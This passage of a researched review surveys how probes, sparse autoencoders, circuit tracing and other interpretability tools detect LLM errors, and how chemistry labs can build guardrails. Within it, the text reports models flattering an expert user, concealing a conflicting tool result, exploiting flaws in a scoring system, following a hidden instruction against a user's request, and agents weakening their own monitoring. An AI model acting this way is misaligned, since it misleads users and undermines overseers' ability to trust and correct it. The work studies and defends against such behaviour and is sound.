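| *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Mathematics | School science | 0.54–0.55 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Biomedical questions | General questions | 0.63–0.65 |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Trivia | Biomedical questions | 0.87 |
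| *Grounding Probes* | Answers based on documents | Summaries from another benchmark | 0.64–0.70 |
| *Grounding Probes* | Answers based on documents | Question answering from another benchmark | 0.84–0.94 |
| *TriLens*, older probe | One of four benchmarks | The other three | 0.68 on average |
| *TriLens*, new detector | One of four benchmarks | The other three | 0.85 on average |

The biomedical probe is the most worrying case for a scientist because its score of 0.97 on its own kind of question would look convincing in a paper, yet it lost most of its advantage over guessing on general questions. Probes can also fail to transfer between much more similar tasks. In the study of fake citations by Chen and colleagues, a probe for false titles was close to useless for detecting false authors in the same references.

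Newer methods don't reliably solve the problem. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes a method that usually beat a standard probe on familiar data, but neither transferred robustly to substantially different datasets. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), Deng, Fang and colleagues instead continue the conversation after an answer and measure how sharply the model's uncertainty jumps. They report larger jumps after hallucinations in every field they tested.

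### Why some probes transfer and others don't

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. A linear probe scores an activation by how far it lies along a single direction, w. Ying and colleagues argue that a model has many directions that separate true from false statements, some of which work across nearly all subjects and others in only one. A probe trained on a single dataset picks up a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on which ones are in the mixture.

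Researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 70B a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular option. But the probes scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on answers that the model had changed to please the user.

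The same situation arises when a chemist writes "I'd expect about 190 °C" in a prompt. If the model abandons a better value to agree with the chemist, a probe trained on ordinary facts may well miss the error. Post-training seems to make such errors harder to detect. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on such answers in the base model, but only 0.62 after post-training.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a broadly useful direction exists, but training on one dataset often fails to find it. A laboratory would therefore do better to train its probe on as many kinds of question and error as it can label. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained probe could miss a new kind of deception. Presumably it could also miss a new kind of honest mistake.

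### Removing length and phrasing as clues

Training on varied data makes a shortcut less useful, but researchers can also try to remove the shortcut from the labels. Models often add detail or hedge in recognisable phrases when they are wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and that 70% of the long answers are wrong but only 30% of the short ones. A probe that measured only length would score 0.70 on this dataset, but 0.50 on one where long and short answers were equally reliable.

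In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and train a probe to predict whether that word is correct.

| Model's answer | Word added | Does the word fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | Yes |
| Right | False | No |
| Wrong | True | No |
| Wrong | False | Yes |

The four cases are equally common in the training data, so half of the long answers have the label "yes" and half have "no", whatever share of them is wrong. Therefore, neither length, phrasing nor the added word predicts the label on its own.

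They trained these probes on trivia questions, using three models with two to three billion parameters. The probes' AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, an unseen set of questions, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure people and things. Probes with ordinary right-or-wrong labels did better on the original trivia for two of the three models, but the balanced version did better in five of the six tests on new data. This is what one would expect if ordinary labels let probes learn clues specific to one dataset.

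With the balanced design, a probe can still take a shortcut by combining length with the added word. It can predict "yes" for a long answer followed by "False" and for a short answer followed by "True", a rule that is right 70% of the time in the example above. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their best probes were small neural networks, which can form such a combination, whereas a linear probe can't easily do so by itself. The probes trained on balanced labels also read the activations at a different token from the ordinary probes, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

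### Whether one direction is enough

Researchers disagree about whether a linear probe captures everything useful. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, make the strongest case for simple probes. They subtract the average activation for true answers from the average for false ones and call the difference the mean shift. Scoring answers only by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.83. A regularised logistic probe, which is also linear but is not restricted to this direction, reached 0.95, and a small neural network did no better. Aiersilan likewise found that neural networks improved on linear probes by at most 0.01.

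Lee and colleagues also report that removing the mean shift from the activations reduced detection to chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because giving any two groups of activations the same average would stop a logistic probe from separating them.

Bhandari and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because their neural networks beat linear probes in five of six tests on new data. But their labels give neural networks an advantage, because whether the added word fits depends on both the word and whether the answer is correct. A neural network can combine these two facts itself, while a linear probe succeeds only if the language model has already combined them. The result therefore doesn't show that detecting correctness alone requires a nonlinear probe.

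A more important difference between the studies is where the answers came from. Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan used true and false answers supplied by benchmarks, whereas a scientist wants to check answers the model wrote. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues applied the mean shift computed from supplied answers to the model's own answers, and the AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The mean shifts for different datasets were also nearly at right angles. A linear boundary may therefore separate true from false answers very well within one dataset, but it has to be refitted for the next.

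A regularised logistic classifier is a sensible starting point for a group building its own probe. Lee and colleagues found that it needed about 500 labelled examples to outperform a simpler probe limited to three directions. A neural network is worth adding only if it also does better on a new kind of question. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing the probe with a naive rule, which takes almost no effort. If answer length or question type predicts errors as well as the probe does, the group doesn't need the activations.

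### Detecting lies and detecting mistakes

Some detectors look for lies, meaning statements that contradict something the model represents as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and unspoken deception effectively, but it counts a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. An invented melting point usually isn't a lie in this sense, because the model had no better value to give.

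The tests reflect this difference. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) discards every question that the model gets wrong under normal conditions, because the aim is to recover knowledge the model has. A detector could score perfectly on such a test and still be useless for finding gaps in that knowledge.

Lie detectors also perform worse on new data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, for example in the role of a company's press officer. They counted an answer given under pressure as a possible lie if it contradicted the neutral one. They trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" about their own conversations. This raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but on other kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking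 a model without this training.

These detectors were retrained language models, not probes, so the result doesn't show that probes would fail similarly. But the detectors seem to have learned the surface form of each situation, much as the RAGTruth detectors could learn to recognise JSON. Labelling was hard here too, since GPT-5 changed about a quarter of the labels when it reviewed them with full information about each case.

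A lie detector could still be useful when an agent reports on its own work, such as when it claims to have run a control experiment that it skipped. Checking the software's log would be a more direct way to find out whether the experiment was run.

### What an alarm means

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct claims. It flags 135 claims, 40 of them wrong. The other 865 claims include 10 errors, an error rate of 1.2%.

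Such a probe is useful even though most of the claims it flags are correct. Checking the 135 flagged claims finds 40 errors, while checking 135 claims at random would find about seven. But a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to perform this well, assuming that the scores of right and wrong claims follow bell curves of equal width. Few of the probes above reached that AUROC on new data. The table uses the same assumption to estimate how weaker probes would perform at a threshold that still flags 10% of correct claims.

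| Probe | Claims flagged | Errors among them | Errors among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.93 | 135 | 40 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| AUROC 0.70 | 110 | 15 (14%) | 35 of 890 (3.9%) |
| AUROC 0.55 | 102 | 7 (7%) | 43 of 898 (4.8%) |
| Guessing | 100 | 5 (5%) | 45 of 900 (5.0%) |

With the near-chance probe, a claim that raises no alarm is almost as likely to be wrong as any other claim. Someone who saw only the alarms might not notice this, since every row has between 100 and 135 alarms and most are false. The group can check by comparing the error rate among flagged claims with the rate in a random sample of claims. The probe is working if 15 of the first 50 flagged claims are wrong, but it is adding very little if only three or four are.

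The result also depends on how often the model is wrong, as it does with agreement scores. If 30% of the claims were wrong, the good probe would leave 60 errors among 690 unflagged claims, or about 9%.

### False beliefs at the edge of knowledge

Research questions are the hardest case for a probe, partly because labels are hard to get. Nobody can mark an answer right or wrong until someone has done the experiment, and published results don't always settle the question. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) notes that papers on the same phenomenon can differ because of their methods or statistical power, and warns that a system limited to "supported" and "refuted" will misclassify claims with inconclusive or conflicting evidence.

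*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model may lack enough information to favour either a statement or its negation, and that a probe with two labels will still place the statement on one side. A score of 0.1 for a statement about an unmeasured amide may therefore mean very little.

The wording of a research claim can also make probes less accurate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, changed their word order and translated them. The less a statement resembled the text models learn from, the worse probes separated true from false, even when the researchers trained the probes on the altered statements. Claims about new results often require unusual terms and sentences, so probes may be less accurate on them for this reason alone.

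A model can represent a false claim in the same way as a true one. Until 1956, textbooks said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but they have 46. A model trained only on text from before then would have learned "48" as an ordinary fact, and a probe that perfectly separated true from false claims in the rest of biology would probably have scored it as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture the overlap between objective facts and what people widely believe. That overlap is large in textbook subjects, but researchers often aim to find out where accepted beliefs are wrong.

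*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar effect in ordinary errors. Some false answers have little connection to what a model has learned about the subject, such as a plausible birthplace for someone it has no information about, and these leave a recognisable trace in the model's activations. Other false answers come from strong but misleading associations, and their activations overlap with those of correct answers. For example, a model that has often seen an amide's name beside the melting point of its hydrochloride salt will recall the wrong value by much the same process as it would the right one. A probe may therefore miss this error, as repeated sampling does.

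*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested probes on models implanted with false facts. Probes trained on general true and false statements mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false. Stricter probes could identify most of the implanted facts, but not the most plausible ones. These stricter probes, however, had been trained on implanted facts already labelled as true or false.

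Even a probe that read a model's beliefs perfectly would be limited by what the model could infer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an honest answer is also true if the model has enough information to guess correctly and understands the world well enough to use it. For an amide nobody has measured, the model may be able to estimate the value well from similar compounds. If it can't, a probe won't find the correct value in its activations.

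## Explaining the mechanism behind an answer

A probe may indicate that "187 °C" is probably wrong, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the number. Suppose a laboratory runs an open-weight model and notices that, when asked for an amide's melting point, it often gives that of the amide's hydrochloride salt. The amide's name may activate a representation of the salt, which then raises the probability of the salt's melting point. To support this explanation, researchers have to find that representation, trace what it affects, and show that changing it changes the answer.

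### Splitting an activation into features

Researchers can rarely read a concept from a single neuron, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this. It is a small network, trained separately from the model, that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

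f = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Here W, b, c and the directions d₁ to dₘ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each fᵢ is the strength of one "feature", dᵢ is the direction that feature adds, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each dᵢ, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without using fewer features.

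The result depends on λ, which the researchers choose. Suppose one description of an activation uses 5 features with a total strength of 6 and leaves a squared error of 1.0, while another uses 50 features with a total strength of 15 and leaves an error of 0.4. The first description has the lower loss when λ = 0.1 (1.6 against 1.9), but the second does when λ = 0.01 (0.55 against 1.06). An SAE's features are therefore one useful way of dividing up an activation, and a different λ would give a different list of features.

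To name a feature, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest. The name is only a hypothesis, since a feature that seems to represent hydrochloride salts might just respond to the letters "HCl". They can test it by setting the feature to a chosen value v while the model runs:

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting v to zero switches the feature off. If the model then stops giving the salt's melting point, and equally large changes to random features have no such effect, the feature probably helped cause the error.

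### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features, or other parts of a model, together with the connections through which they produce an output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE. Its 30 million features reproduce what the model's neurons compute, so the researchers could calculate how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. For each prompt, they drew a graph of these contributions and removed the minor ones.

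One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used the intermediate step.

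The graph describes a substitute for the model, and the two don't match perfectly. The researchers represent the differences as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Their method also guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and the interventions that test it, so they rely most on changes in the model's actual output.

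### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Two of these cases bear directly on whether to rely on an LLM's answer. In the first, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is obscure, and Claude replied that it could find no record of such a person. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever someone asks Claude a question. Features for unfamiliar names made these features more active.

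When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball". The researchers then strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, which made Claude name an apparently random sport, such as chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it hedge.

This mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but can't recall the fact requested. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline this question too.

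Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity. Earlier work by Javier Ferrando and colleagues gives the explanation some independent support. They used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names in open-weight Gemma models, and showed that these features affected whether the model would answer.

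A chemist can test this mechanism in an ordinary chat window. If the mechanism is right, a model should guess more often about a famous compound than an obscure one, even when nobody has measured the property for either. The chemist could ask 50 unanswerable questions about well-known drugs and 50 about obscure amides. If the model declines 40 of the questions about amides but only 10 of those about drugs, then getting an answer is better evidence that the compound is famous than that the model has the value.

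### Adding one way and explaining another

In the second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two routes at once. One gave an estimate of about 92. The other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

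This explanation is valid but not faithful, so it is a poor basis for predicting which sums the model would get wrong. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, and that training separately produced a method of adding that gave the right answers.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in unexpected places, including references. In one passage, the model had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A model can therefore work out a reference's year from its volume number without recalling the paper. A year that fits the volume is weak evidence that the paper exists, since the year and volume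 could easily match in an invented reference too.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An SAE feature needs a label, and reading a circuit takes expertise. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool whose output anyone can read. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The first, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor R, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover h. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

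L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that lets the reconstructor get closer to h. The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained,

1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and 1 is perfect. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

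This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. To make the text readable from the start, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking as it read a passage. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

In one of their case studies, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Text from the autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the question. The model's answer was right, but a scientist who asks for a computed result needs to know if the number came from somewhere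 else. Comparing the model's answer with the tool's log would reveal the discrepancy without interpretability methods.

The researchers also tested whether the text describes something that affects the model's behaviour. Opus was writing a couplet, and the autoencoder's text suggested that Opus planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the text. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

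The tool's main weakness is that it produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's internal reasoning. The verbaliser is itself an LLM, so it could infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

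The computation required is another obstacle. Training the tool for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. A laboratory could use it to suggest explanations for a few puzzling answers, but not to screen thousands of melting points.

### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation h would change the final-layer activation at the same token and at later ones, and average this over a thousand prompts:

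J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from the way the model is using it in one particular text. To read an activation, they compute

scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where U is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activation into scores for tokens, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words. For one prompt, which contained a protein's raw sequence, the list named the protein's biological function.

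The main test was to swap one word's direction for another's and see whether the answer changed to match. When Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

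These directions make up a small part of the model's activity but have a large effect on what it reports. In another test, the researchers asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and split its representation of each item into a part that the lens could read and a part that it couldn't. The readable part carried only about 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another item's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the other part.

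The lens can identify only concepts that have a single token, so it would probably miss a rare amide whose name spans several. It lists words without showing how they relate. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and some from later layers make no sense either.

Some processing also bypasses these representations. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in them while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict in advance which tasks will depend on the representations the lens detects. If "salt" appears on the list just before the model gives a melting point, the chemist has a possible explanation to test, but its absence doesn't rule out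 that the model confused the amide with its salt.

### Plausible explanations of untrained networks

Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), have produced plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this problem is similar to one in a 2009 brain-scanning study, in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for chance.

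The paper demonstrates this with BERT, an older language model. Probes trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But probes trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights also beat chance, and the trained model's advantage over them was not statistically significant at any layer. The words of a review carry much of the information themselves, and some of it remains after passing through random layers.

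Some findings survive this test. In a small model called Pythia, a probe could predict a place's latitude and longitude moderately well before the place's name had passed through any layers. Random layers made the prediction worse, while the trained model's later layers did significantly better than random ones. So the model had learned something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

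The paper turns this comparison into a significance test. Run the same analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Suppose a probe scores 0.80 and 3 of the 20 copies score at least as high. Then p = 4/21 ≈ 0.19, and the probe provides little evidence that the model learned anything relevant in training.

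Even when a finding passes this test, several explanations can fit the same evidence. Suppose that two features, A and B, are both active when the model reads the amide's name, and that either one is enough to produce the salt's melting point. Switching off only one of them leaves the answer unchanged. One group could report that A explains the error and another that B does, and each could show that its feature is sufficient. They can settle the matter by activating each feature alone for a compound where neither is normally active. If each produces the error, both belong in the explanation. Real networks often have such backup routes, so a feature may still matter even if removing it doesn't change the answer.

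Some researchers think better methods will solve these problems without a new emphasis on statistics. The paper argues in response that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical controls under another name. It also accepts that exploratory work, which only aims to generate hypotheses, doesn't need all of these controls.

A reviewer who reads that a "salt feature" causes a model's wrong melting points could ask for five checks:

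| Check | What the researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Random-network baseline | Repeat the analysis on at least 20 randomised copies of the model and report p |
| Rival explanations | Test whether the feature really responds to the letters "HCl", the length of the name or the fame of the compound |
| Uncertainty | Repeat the analysis with new compounds, random seeds and dictionary sizes, and report how much the result varies |
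| Causal test | Switch the feature off where the model is wrong and on where it is right, and compare the effects with equally large changes to random features |
| Replication | Have another group repeat the work on compounds it chooses, and on a second model |

Training a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of 20 random networks would take a lot of compute. Baselines that need less include shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of layers. Each rules out a different explanation, so the researchers should report which one they used.

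### Whether sparse autoencoders are useful in practice

SAEs have done poorly in several practical tests. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, including ones with few examples, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data. The SAE features gave no consistent advantage. That year, a Google DeepMind team found that ordinary probes were better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests, especially on new kinds of data, and made SAEs a lower priority in its research.

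Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report another negative result. They had an AI agent investigate a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An SAE did not reliably help the agent discover this, but a natural language autoencoder did. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their common cause.

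One reply is that most of these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. If a laboratory knows what it wants to detect and has labelled examples, a probe can learn to detect it directly. An SAE is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to label. The audit is a partial counterexample because its goal was to discover something unknown, but its SAE had been trained only on general text. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model. Anthropic's researchers still use SAEs, which a June note in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls "a valuable tool".

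For the chemist, this suggests that a probe is the better choice for flagging doubtful melting points, and that an SAE may help to find out what they have in common.

### What a mechanism can offer a scientist

Knowing a mechanism can expose a shortcut. If the laboratory confirms that its model confuses amides with their salts, it knows to recheck every compound that has a common salt, including those for which the model's confidence appeared high. The laboratory can also predict where the model should be reliable and test that prediction against measured values.

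A mechanism may also reveal something the model has learned that scientists haven't recorded. In *InterPLM* (2024), Elana Simon and James Zou applied SAEs to ESM-2, which learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. ESM-2 is a scientific foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on a large body of scientific data. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known biological concepts such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 neurons.

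One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids found in a family of enzymes. It was also strongly active in a protein for which Swiss-Prot, a curated database, listed no Nudix box. A separate database, InterPro, did list one, confirming the gap in Swiss-Prot that the feature had pointed to. InterPro identifies such patterns largely by comparing sequences, so its entry shows that the pattern is there, but finding out whether the protein works as an enzyme would take a laboratory experiment.

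Whatever the mechanism, a complete account of how a model computes an answer can't show that the answer is true. If a model had learned the old, incorrect count of 48 human chromosomes, researchers could trace its recall of "48" from the first token to the last without finding any fault in the computation. To discover the error, they would have to count the chromosomes.

### When outsiders can't look inside

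Only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so other groups have to test Anthropic's methods on open-weight models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained autoencoders for this purpose, and Jacobian lens readings are also available for open models. However, a successful replication on Gemma shows only that the method works on that model, and doesn't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude.

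Outsiders can sometimes test the behaviour a mechanism is meant to explain, but they may not be able to reproduce even that. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who had asked for odd ones, because a hidden instruction rewarded even numbers. The researchers report that the result depended on small details of the setup and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

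A scientist whose conclusions depend on a mechanism should therefore use an open-weight model and keep a copy of the exact version, so that a reviewer can repeat the analysis. With a closed model, the scientist can still derive predictions from published mechanisms, as in the test with famous drugs and obscure amides.

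## Setting up guardrails for research

A laboratory can keep an error out of its data without knowing how the model made the error. For example, a script can reject every melting point given without a source. Guardrails like this one check only the model's output, so they work with any model, including a closed commercial one.

### A framework for science

Pantha and colleagues sort the guardrails that science needs into four dimensions. The table adds an example of each from the chemist's work.

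| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Verification, uncertainty, attribution, consistency, hallucination, context, up-to-date knowledge | The model gives a melting point that a later paper corrected |
| Ethics and bias | Fairness, effects on society | A summary favours the hypothesis with the most papers behind it |
| Safety | Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, harmful output | Odd notation in a PDF leads the model to an impossible structure |
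| Legal compliance | Intellectual property and copyright | The model reproduces a publisher's table without permission |

Pantha and colleagues also group methods by how far each reaches into the model. White-box methods change the model itself, for example by training it further on specialised data. Black-box methods filter or check its inputs and outputs. Grey-box methods combine internal and external measures, and they count retrieval and human review among these. That label is a little misleading, because a laboratory can add either to a commercial model without access to its internals. White-box methods require the model's weights, good training data and retraining as findings change, so most laboratories will rely on the other two.

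Pantha and colleagues also suggest remedies for the gaps they see in general-purpose guardrails, such as outdated knowledge. A model's training stops at some date, and the model presents superseded findings as confidently as current ones. Retrieval helps if the index is up to date, and a script can also look up each cited paper for corrections and retractions.

Conflicting findings are harder to handle. Pantha and colleagues suggest that a system could favour the scientific consensus or point out the disagreement. In the earlier example of five papers on one amide, a rule that favoured the consensus would have picked the wrong melting point, because the dissenting paper had used the purest sample. It is safer for the software to report both values and send the conflict to a chemist.

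For attribution, they recommend connecting the model to databases such as PubMed and Crossref. This deals with most invented references, but not with citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which Jeong found to be far more common.

The framework is a good checklist, but it is not evidence that any of these guardrails work. Pantha and colleagues matched methods to problems by citing other people's research and ran no tests of their own.

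Developers have since built some of what the framework recommends. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) announced an application in which every output comes with a history of how the software made it. In OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, which is still a research preview, the user checks the input files, approves the analysis plan and inspects quality measures before moving on. A history makes it much easier to trace an error once someone suspects one, but it doesn't alert anyone to the error.

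Testing has lagged behind. Ai2 observes that much of the safety work on AI for science concerns catastrophic risks in fields such as biology and nuclear physics. It has also proposed benchmarks for ordinary research conduct, which would check, for example, whether an agent opens files it has no permission to use. These had not moved past the proposal stage in November 2026, so laboratories have to test their own guardrails.

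### Six checks in order

Suppose the chemist's group has an LLM agent read 400 papers and build a database of how fast amides break down in water. For each compound, the agent records a half-life, the time it takes half of it to break down. The group could set up six checks, starting with those that apply before the agent starts.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
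| Limits on data and file access | The agent tries to overwrite the raw measurements | The agent misreads a file it may open |
| Approved sources | A value from a retracted paper | A misprint in a sound paper |
| Units, ranges and formats | A negative half-life, or one with no unit | A plausible value from the wrong row of a table |
| Code tests | A script that converts minutes to hours by multiplying by 60 | Correct code for an equation that doesn't suit the data |
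| Automated source checks | A number that appears nowhere in the cited paper | A number that appears there for a different compound |
| Escalation to a person | Two papers that conflict because one used impure samples | An error that no earlier check flagged |

The operating system should enforce the access limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt such as "do not change the raw data". The group can make the raw data read-only, give the agent its own folder to write in, and block network connections except to approved databases. If an agent runs laboratory equipment, the equipment needs its own limits on temperature and on which reagents it may combine. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the group should keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

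A list of approved sources can make omissions worse. If a research group approves only well-known journals, it will miss careful measurements published in little-read ones. It would do better to approve sources by a rule, such as "original measurements with a described method and no retraction", and keep a list of what the rule excluded.

A range based on what the chemist expects will reject true but surprising values, and the database will then confirm the chemist's expectations. The script should reject only impossible values and flag unusual ones for a person to check.

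Code tests run a script on inputs whose answers the group already knows. For example, the group can generate artificial data for a compound with a half-life of 10 hours and see whether the script returns 10. A person should choose the test cases and work out the expected answers. If the model writes both the script and the test, it can make the same mistake in both, and the test will pass.

The automated source check uses software to do the manual citation check. It looks up each reference, searches the paper for the number, and may use an LLM to judge whether the passage supports the claim. A person then reviews every entry that fails and a random sample of those that pass. Without that sample, the reviewer would see only the errors the software caught, and the group could not tell how many it missed.

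### A plausible value from the wrong row

One of the 400 papers measured the same amide at two temperatures, both at pH 9:

| Temperature | Half-life |
|---|---|
| 25 °C | 310 hours |
| 60 °C | 9.4 hours |

The chemist wants the value at 25 °C, and the model returns "9.4 hours". The unit is right, and the value falls well within the permitted range of, say, one minute to ten years. The entry also passes the source check, because the paper exists, has not been retracted and contains the number 9.4 beside the right compound.

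The error matters to anyone who uses the database. With a half-life of 310 hours, about 95% of the amide is left after a day at 25 °C (2^(−24/310) ≈ 0.95), but with a half-life of 9.4 hours, only about 17% would be left. A colleague who trusted the shorter figure might throw away a good solution, or blame a failed experiment on a compound that had barely changed.

It is better to have the model extract every row with its conditions, without telling it which row the chemist needs, and let ordinary code pick the row at 25 °C. If the model is told that the chemist wants 25 °C, then even when it must record the temperature along with the half-life, it may write "25 °C" beside the wrong number, and the format check will accept it. The script can also test whether the half-life falls as the temperature rises, as it normally does for this kind of reaction. If the model swaps the half-lives at two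 temperatures, the test fails.

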